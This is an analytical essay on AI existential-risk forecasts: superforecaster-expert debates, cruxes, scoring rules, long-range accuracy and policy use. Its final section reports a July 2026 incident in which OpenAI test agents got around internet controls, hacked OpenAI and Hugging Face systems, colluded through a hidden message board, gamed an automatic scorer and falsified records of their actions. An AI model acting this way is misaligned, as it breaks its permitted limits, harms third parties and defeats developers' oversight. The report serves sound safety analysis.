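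| Experts chosen by the worried group agree that a theoretical solution to alignment exists | 5%, then 2% | 5%, then 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, then 40% | 2%, then 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, then 28% | 5%, then 1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5%, then 17% | 0.25%, then 1.3% |

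Most of the worried group's best cruxes concerned alignment research and the abilities of AI systems. A theoretical solution to alignment would nearly eliminate the median worried participant's fear but wouldn't affect the median sceptic's view. Sceptics cared more about technology capable of killing everyone and about AI systems actually seeking power, for example by interfering in an election on their own initiative.

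Each group's most valuable crux was whether people like them would change their minds. For the worried experts, those people were five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it would make no difference to them if these researchers changed their views. The answer should widen the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert by about 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably not just deferring to their peers. They may have reasoned that if people they trust change their minds, something important must have happened. That is sensible for one person, but if every superforecaster waits for the others, a good argument may never be considered fairly.

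Several popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group. These included whether the American economy grows by 4% a year, whether AI becomes a partisan issue, and whether the government requires companies to test AI systems before release. Sometimes the problem was the question's wording. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of it had no value. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce.

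The forecasts are also noisy. When asked how their probability would change if AI killed large numbers of people in two separate events, the median worried participant went down to 17% in the detailed version of the question but up to 37% in the quick one. With so few participants, only a handful of cruxes had a clear place in the ranking.

The averaging rule explains part of the weak result. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, so no sceptic could consistently expect to move much. The institute adds that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already, though this isn't logically necessary. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair at 1% and 40% who disagree almost entirely about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030. Both would move to 90% if it did and below 1% if it didn't, so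 the answer would settle nearly all of their disagreement. None of the events the real participants considered would have settled so much of theirs.

Several events together might have a larger effect than any single one, but the project didn't cover combinations. Participants may also have imagined different things when they read the same question. Asked about an AI system that resists being switched off, a worried person might picture one fighting off governments, while a sceptic might picture a minor laboratory result that only technically meets the definition.

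### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups expected different things in the long run, although they agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

They disagreed much more about the consequences. The median worried participant put the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 at 12%, compared with 0.02% for the median sceptic. For AI causing extinction unintentionally, the medians were 3% and 0.01%. The two groups gave similar answers about some lesser harms. For a large drop in human well-being caused by people misusing AI, the worried group's median was 2% and the sceptics' was 4%.

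At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broad class of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction through AI, the loss of half the human population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

| When the first bad outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
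| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row gives a total risk of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours was referring to these figures when it reported that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to almost 40%, more than their 30% total. This can happen without a mistake because the median for each row can come from a different person, but it means the comparison is rough.

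Humanity could survive and recover from most of the outcomes on which the two groups nearly agree, so the 30% isn't a long-run p(doom). How unusual an answer of 50% is depends on the question. Someone who gives even odds to a serious disaster from AI in the next thousand years is only 10 to 20 points above the typical member of either group, but would be far above both medians if they gave the same odds to an existential catastrophe by 2100.

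The difference in timing reflects a disagreement about what happens after AI matches people at most mental work. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, as self-driving cars have shown, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, for example because of its cost or a collective decision. The median worried participant gave this a 4% chance.

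Worried participants answered that human-level AI would speed up AI research, so systems far beyond human level would soon follow. Such systems would not need robots, because they could bribe or blackmail people, or do much of the damage through computers.

The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill people. Sceptics argued that an AI system could have almost any goal, and that few of those goals require killing everyone. One pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Worried participants replied that a system could kill people without having that as a goal, as a side effect of taking land, energy and materials for something else. One added that making some AI systems safe by restricting what they can do wouldn't be enough, since those systems might then be unable to stop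 an unrestricted one.

The two sides could agree about what will happen and still disagree about what it means for the risk. The median worried participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The highest sceptical answer was below the lowest worried one. The question was still a poor crux, because ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI must be fairly controllable if people can use it to produce so much, and others that AI capable of this would be dangerous. Learning whether such growth happens should widen the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5%.

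### Two general outlooks

The last explanation was that the dispute comes from differences that go beyond AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

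One commenter on the institute's summary took the sceptics' firmness as evidence against the worried experts' case. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction is a strong sign that it is wrong too. The commenter also suspected worried researchers of being less impartial, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by going from 0.1% to 2%.

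Another commenter thought the worried group relied on theory because of its position in the debate. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, but anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the future will be different, and that explanation will probably be theoretical. On this view, the sceptics' firmness may show only that they rely on base rates that powerful AI would make obsolete.

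The first interpretation gives too much weight to the sceptics' refusal to move. The organisers had chosen people whose estimates were below 1% in a tournament with four months of discussion, so they were likely to stay low in the second debate whether or not the danger was real. Suppose, for illustration, that such a group would stay put 95% of the time if the danger were small and 80% of the time if it were large. The likelihood ratio would then be 80/95, which would move a person at even odds down to about 46%. For the same reason, the worried group's refusal to come down to 0.1% is weak evidence of danger.

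But nearly all the sceptics expected AI to outdo people at most mental work by 2100, which would be unprecedented, so they weren't simply extrapolating from the past. If a catastrophe requires such AI, their median answers imply that, given such AI, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is only about 0.13%, compared with about 23% for the worried group. The sceptics' figure is low partly because killing everyone is difficult. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic said 1%, about ten times the figure for an existential catastrophe, and the median worried participant said 32%. Most of the sceptics' remaining confidence seems to come from assuming that change will be slow and that people will respond well.

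Events during the project gave some support to the sceptics' argument that worried experts underestimate how many safeguards society will adopt. Three worried participants lowered their estimates of the danger because governments and the public had reacted more strongly than they expected. But a reaction within a few weeks does not show that the safeguards will work.

We also don't know how general these outlooks are. A third commenter objected that worried people might trust long arguments only about AI, which would suggest they were making an exception for a favourite idea. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out whether the difference appears in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments make better or worse forecasts. It also suspects that the two groups differ in personality. The sceptics met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, which may mean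 they were more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experience. But most of the sceptics were experienced forecasters doing familiar work, which could explain their diligence just as well.

The organisers chose the 22 participants for their disagreement, so the final medians of 0.12% and 20% cannot show what sceptics or worried experts think in general. Sceptics had to put the risk below 1% and worried experts above 10%, and these limits largely determined the gap between the groups. A compromise found by averaging the two medians would therefore partly reflect the organisers' choice of limits. The worried participants also came largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, which has long discussed AI risk, so their opinions were probably not independent.

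Open Philanthropy paid for the project, helped choose the worried participants, and recommended some of the sceptics' reading. Even if it wanted the worried side to win, its influence is unlikely to explain the main result, because the sceptics barely changed their estimates and the worried group lowered theirs.

Most of the project's questions will have answers in 2030, when it will be clearer which group made the better short-term forecasts. The institute leaves open how far people should then trust that group's forecasts for 2100.

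## Forecasting records: whether past accuracy shows whom to believe

A person who can't decide which camp has the better arguments might adopt the probability of the camp that makes better predictions. This works only if a forecasting record measures skill and skill on questions with known outcomes carries over to a question whose outcome is unknown.

### What calibration leaves out

Forecasters can easily be calibrated without being informative. Suppose someone gives each of ten events a 50% chance, and five happen. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated because half the events happened, but they didn't help anyone predict which ones would.

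The Brier score (the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions) takes this into account, because it combines three quantities:

Brier score = calibration error + base uncertainty − discrimination

To calculate them, an analyst groups the questions that received the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the share for all questions. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Base uncertainty, which the forecaster cannot change, is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened.

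| Forecasts on the ten questions | Calibration error | Base uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% for five (four happened), 20% for five (one happened) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% for the same two groups | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The last two forecasters are equally good at telling what will happen from what won't, but the one who says 100% and 0% is overconfident and gets a worse score.

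The decomposition is useless for a single question. The event either happened or didn't, so b is 1 or 0, and base uncertainty and discrimination are both zero. The 0.25 that a forecast of 50% always scores then counts entirely as calibration error, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated over a hundred other questions. Nobody can say whether 50% is a well-calibrated answer about AI catastrophe, so people can only examine the forecaster's other forecasts.

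People who say 50% whenever they have no idea will do badly on questions about rare events. If 12% of the events in a set happen, answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, while answering 0% every time gives 0.12 (lower is better).

### The tournament's first results

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts failed to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Four of the resolved questions were about AI progress, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

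| Actual result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected less progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. The average probabilities they gave to the four results imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favour of the experts' view of how fast AI improves. Multiplying the separate ratios for each result gives about 65, but the results are not independent, since rapid progress in language models probably explains all of them. The correct ratio is likely to be much closer to 2.5 than to 65.

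On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. On both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did. The AI experts may have understood something that superforecasters missed, or experts may tend to be optimistic about their own fields, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate on AI.

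Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

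The institute had hoped to learn whether people who are right about the near future have a particular view of existential risk, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

These results therefore give an undecided person no reason to choose a camp or to move to 50%. A record that fits both camps equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change anyone's credence.

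The lack of a correlation also doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging existential risk. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on people's scores, which weakens any correlation between those scores and their views of the risk. Suppose the true correlation between lasting skill and a person's view of the risk is 0.3, but lasting skill accounts for only a fifth of the variation in measured accuracy. Researchers would then see a correlation of about 0.3 × √0.2, or 0.13. Even if there were no true correlation, a group of 169 people would show one at least that far from zero about one time in twelve. The questions also ranged from bioweapons to solar power, so most of them did not test anyone's understanding of AI.

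Dismissing the sceptics because superforecasters underestimated AI progress would be just as hasty. The sceptics and worried experts in the later debate disagreed mainly about what would happen after AI outdid people at most mental work, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

### Forecasts of AI since then

Experts still underestimate some kinds of progress. In a LEAP survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

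A reader pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant it had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 did much better than any earlier model, but only two of the problems it solved were ones that no earlier model had solved.

LEAP's forecasts of AI's time horizon, METR's term for the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, also soon looked too low. In the survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the median expert expected the horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while the median superforecaster said 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast,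 and a horizon only a tenth longer would exceed the experts'. The experts' median could still have been right for the end of the year, but only if progress almost stopped for more than seven months.

The experts' longer forecast fits poorly with their shorter one. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. Yet the median expert gave an even chance that it would get there by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The experts must have expected progress to slow, or else answered the two questions without comparing them.

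Superforecasters were therefore more aggressive than experts this time, whereas in 2022 they had been less so. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. They seem to have learned from being too cautious in 2022, so their record from that year is a weaker guide to how well they forecast AI now.

### Forecasts over decades

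Accuracy on questions that resolve in a year or two may be weak evidence of accuracy on questions that take a lifetime to resolve. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more but could learn very little. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 left unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so if half of someone's predictions came true, we can't tell whether they meant 50% and were well calibrated or meant 90% and were badly overconfident.

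As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range forecasting studies had ever checked their accuracy. He paid researchers to collect and judge other old forecasts, but decided the results were too flawed to support any major conclusion.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments produced the idea of a superforecaster, wrote that expert accuracy in his early research "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser found that accuracy did decline, but by less than he had assumed from that description. In a later project of Tetlock's, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50%, a crude measure of accuracy, no more often than chance about a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead, but we can only guess whether their advantage would last for decades.

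*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. By 2022 the answers were known.

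| | Calibration error | Base uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.033 | 0.097 |
| Borders: others | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.038 | 0.092 |

All four groups were well calibrated. The nuclear specialists did better because they were twice as good at picking out the countries that would acquire nuclear weapons. The border specialists had no such advantage. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over 25 years, but it doesn't always, and nobody has established whether AI danger is more like nuclear proliferation or border disputes.

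Tetlock and colleagues warn against concluding much from the success. The groups were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock had picked subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period turned out to be calm. People forecasting AI are much less likely to have either slow change or a calm period to help them.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, over periods of up to a century.

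| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better score so far. If someone had used one by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. A single chance outcome decides this comparison. Trusting the specialists more makes no difference over the longer periods, because the two groups gave nearly the same answers for them. In the AI tournament, by contrast, the groups disagreed sharply about the long run, but neither had the better short-run record.

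Tetlock and colleagues also argue that the Brier score gives too small a penalty to people who dismiss a disaster that then happens. They recommend the logarithmic score for such events, −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
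| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If a disaster occurs, someone who gave it a 0.1% chance does only slightly worse under the Brier score than someone who gave it 10%, but receives three times the penalty under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a better reason to think hard about small probabilities.

While the outcome is unknown, observers can at least check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with one another. If the risk is f each year and the years are independent, the risk over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A risk of 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. The nuclear specialists followed this formula more closely than the other forecasters and were also more accurate. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 50% over the next 74 years and expects a constant risk should put it at about 0.9% for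 any one year. If they say 5% for next year alone, they need to explain why the danger is concentrated in that year or change one of the numbers.

### Scoring a forecast before the outcome

Because researchers can't wait until 2100 to check forecasts against what happened, some have tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, the best way to predict another careful group's answers is to work out the truth yourself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept that on some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

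The case for rewarding forecasters who predict another group's median is less convincing when they know that the group disagrees with them. Suppose a worried researcher believes that the chance of catastrophe is 40% but expects the other group's median to be 3%. The researcher gets the highest reward by answering 3%, so the data won't include the researcher's own view unless the organisers ask for it separately. Narayanan and Kapoor add that extra effort would uncover little evidence, and that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public. Forecasters in a future tournament could adjust those medians slightly, and their answers would then converge without anyone having learned more about the danger.

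Another method is to name a judge in advance. Muehlhauser describes a question about whether a new kind of nuclear reaction would prove effective. Two named people were to settle it, and a panel of three physicists would decide if they disagreed. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. LEAP defines AGI in more detail and leaves the verdict to its own panel. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Naming a judge makes a vague question answerable, but forecasters then have to predict how the judge will decide as well as what will happen.

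LEAP's early question about rapid progress, which the institute itself first misreported, shows how easily people can confuse the two. It asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, not how probable rapid progress was. Suppose a person sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to choose that description if it is accurate, and 10% to choose it if it isn't. They could sensibly give any of three answers:

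| What the person thinks the question asks for | Answer |
|---|---|
| The probability of rapid progress | 20% |
| The panel's share, scored by squared error | 26% |
| The panel's share, scored by absolute error | 10% |

The 26% is the average share they expect (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), which is the best answer when large misses are penalised much more than small ones. The 10% is the share they think most likely, which is best when the penalty is proportional to the size of the miss. LEAP scored by squared error, which favours the 26%, but few respondents can have worked this out, especially as the question took up more than three pages. One of them later admitted misreading it.

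The institute asked about a panel's verdict because nobody can score a belief about "rapid progress" without an agreed way to decide whether progress was rapid, and a panel's view is less eccentric than any single member's. The institute could have avoided the confusion by asking two questions, one for the person's own probability and one for the panel's verdict.

### Whether governments should ignore the numbers

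Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI. They write that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. A government that limits people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, must justify the limit to those people with more than an unexplained probability.

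They consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but they think no past event is similar enough to AI catastrophe. Another is to calculate the probability from a theory. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can work out from nuclear tests how large an impact would ruin agriculture. No such theory covers how people will develop and govern AI. That leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has a good record on comparable questions.

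They argue that no record could be good enough, because existential risks may be so small that nobody could detect an exaggeration. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for a better Brier score.

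So many questions are needed partly because the two forecasters answer different ones, and differences in luck outweigh the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern such rare events, so a tournament devoted to them would need far fewer than 100,000. That is still many more than any existing tournament has resolved, so exaggeration of small risks can be detected in principle but not yet in practice.

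The thought experiment also has little bearing on a person at even odds, because it concerns the difference between 1% and one in a million. Confusing 1% with 50% is much easier to detect. If someone gives 50% to each of ten independent events that really have a 1% chance, there is a 90% chance that none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that result would be only one in a thousand. The obstacle here is finding ten past events that resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough to count.

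Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, and stating a high p(doom) can show commitment to a cause. They also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates heavily. This last argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge in a note, such rules reward forecasters for reporting the average of their range. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 10% should report about 5%, which looks high compared with 0.01% but is the right number for weighing expected losses.

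Narayanan and Kapoor say they find the reasons to suspect that the risk is underestimated less persuasive than the reasons to suspect that it is overestimated. They say they leave the former out because the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. A commenter objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The commenter agreed, but wanted policies that would also help if the risk were high.

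Another reply is that a rough number may be good enough for a particular choice. A researcher quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that p(doom) matters only for specific decisions. If a measure is worth taking at any risk above 1%, a government doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 5% or 50%. This reply is weaker if the risk might not reach even 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even the typical superforecaster's estimate, which was well below 1%, could be far too high.

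A second commenter raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. Governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For asteroids, scientists can calculate the danger if people do nothing, then consider what a defence would achieve. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two people can give different probabilities because they imagine different amounts of safety work, much as respondents did when surveys did not specify how governments would react.

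Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where outcomes are known soon enough to show which forecasters are skilled. Such forecasts can affect a person's p(doom), but the effect is limited. Even if the forecasters with the best record on AI convinced someone that rapid progress was certain, that person would reach only 10%, the median LEAP expert's probability of a global catastrophe in that scenario. To get near even odds, they would have to change their view of how dangerous very capable AI would be, and no forecaster has a record on that question.

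## Observations of AI systems: why incidents and quiet years settle so little

People have no forecasting record for this question, but they can watch how today's AI systems behave. Sceptics cite the years without a catastrophe, and worried people cite cases in which AI systems broke out of their developers' control. Both are evidence, though usually weaker than the people citing them assume.

### Years without a catastrophe

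Suppose one view puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 50%, with the same risk in each of the 74 years, and another puts it at almost zero. The chance of getting through the next three years safely is 0.5^(3/74), or about 97%, on the first view and almost 100% on the second. Three quiet years therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 0.97, and someone who began evenly split between the two views would then give the first a probability of 49.3%.

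The shift is even smaller if the danger comes late. People who mainly fear systems far more capable than today's may expect the yearly risk to rise. The table shows the person's credence in the first view after different numbers of quiet years, assuming either a constant yearly risk or one that doubles every ten years. Both give a total risk of 50% by 2100.

| Quiet years | Constant risk | Risk doubles every ten years |
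|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49.3% | 49.98% |
| 10 | 47.7% | 49.9% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 49.3% |
| 74 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If the risk rises in this way, thirty quiet years are no more informative than three would be if the risk were constant. Someone who reached 2100 safely would still give the first view one chance in three, because survival had an even chance under that view.

Someone split between these two views puts the chance of catastrophe at only about 25%. A person at even odds may instead be torn between a view that puts the chance at 5% and one that puts it at 95%. If the yearly risk is constant in both views, three quiet years lower that person's estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100 from 50% to about 47%. A small part of that drop occurs because three fewer years remain in which a catastrophe could happen.

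Quiet years count for more against predictions of early disaster. If the first view had given a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years, three quiet years would cut a person's credence in it from 50% to 33%. But a 10% risk over ten years, close to the Hubinger estimate that alarmed so many people, leaves about a 97% chance of three safe years, so three quiet years hardly test it.

Not seeing a warning sign can be more informative than not seeing a catastrophe, because worried people expect warning signs sooner. Even so, the median worried expert's forecasts in the 2023 debate imply that if evaluators found no dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, a period of more than seven years, the likelihood ratio would be only about 0.9.

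### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to, they then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

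In its technical report, OpenAI dates the main break-in at Hugging Face to July 11–13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

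Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to pass anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They wrongly assumed it would check how they got their answers. OpenAI says many kept going for days after finding an answer the scorer would have accepted. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, then carried on.

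These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, but had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The researchers accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments. They admit that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

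Investigators have therefore established what the agents did much more firmly than why they did it. OpenAI found that the research model's training had rewarded attempts to cheat, and that these attempts had become more common during training. It thinks this may have contributed to the break-in, but Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check OpenAI's account. Neither investigation shows that the agents wanted power for its own sake, or that the same model would have acted this way under the safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products.

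On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A second company's involvement suggests that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. It also suggests that AI companies have been running dangerous tests carelessly, which could explain the incidents at both companies.

### What the sceptics had asked to see

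The sceptics in the 2023 debate wanted real-world demonstrations, and the project's best crux for narrowing disagreement concerned such a demonstration. The crux was whether, by December 31, 2030, METR or a project with similar aims would conclude that state-of-the-art AI models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources", and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

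The July incident resembles parts of this, because the agents collected login details and pooled computing power, which are resources of a kind. But the main findings that Wijk and colleagues list concern communication, cheating and tampering with records. The findings do not include a conclusion that the models can copy themselves or avoid being switched off, so they do not meet the question's conditions. OpenAI also stopped the tests once its staff understood what was happening.

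A later evaluation could still meet the conditions, though people may disagree about what the third requires. Rosenberg and colleagues explain it as resisting shutdown outside a controlled environment. Keeping spare copies on rented computers might be enough, or the system might have to survive a government's determined effort to shut it down. Under the study's rules, researchers at Open Philanthropy or a similar group decide which evaluators count, and a panel of experts settles the question if evaluators disagree.

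Another question, which fits the incident better, was whether AI developers would try "to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" after it showed power-seeking behaviour. The system had to have cost at least $10 million to develop, and the qualifying behaviours included hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents hacked on their own initiative, and OpenAI then quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it very probably cost more than $10 million. The study's organisers would still have to decide whether quarantining a model counts as disabling it.

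The table compares the incident with four of the study's questions. For each group, it gives the median probability that the answer will be yes by 2030, then the median probability of an existential catastrophe if the answer is yes. At the start of the project, the medians were 25% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Did the July incident meet it? | Worried group | Sceptics |
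|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI has all three abilities | Not on the main findings | 25%, then 25% | 1%, then 1% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking system | Arguably | 30%, then 30% | 5%, then 0.2% |
| AI proves capable of sustained deception of human experts | Probably not | 15%, then 18% | 5%, then 0.22% |
| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage within three days | No | 17%, then 32% | 3%, then 0.25% |

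Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all small. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, so a strict judge would probably not count this as sustained deception of human experts.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which was also the study's label for the question in the last row, but the two uses mean very different things. A sceptic who said in 2023 that a warning shot would change their mind is therefore not being inconsistent if they hold the same view after July 2026.

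Even if the organisers decide that OpenAI did try to disable a power-seeking system, the median sceptic's own forecast implies a rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. That would double the sceptic's odds, whereas the worried group's rise from 25% to 30% would multiply its odds by about 1.3. Yet the gap between the groups would grow by almost five percentage points.

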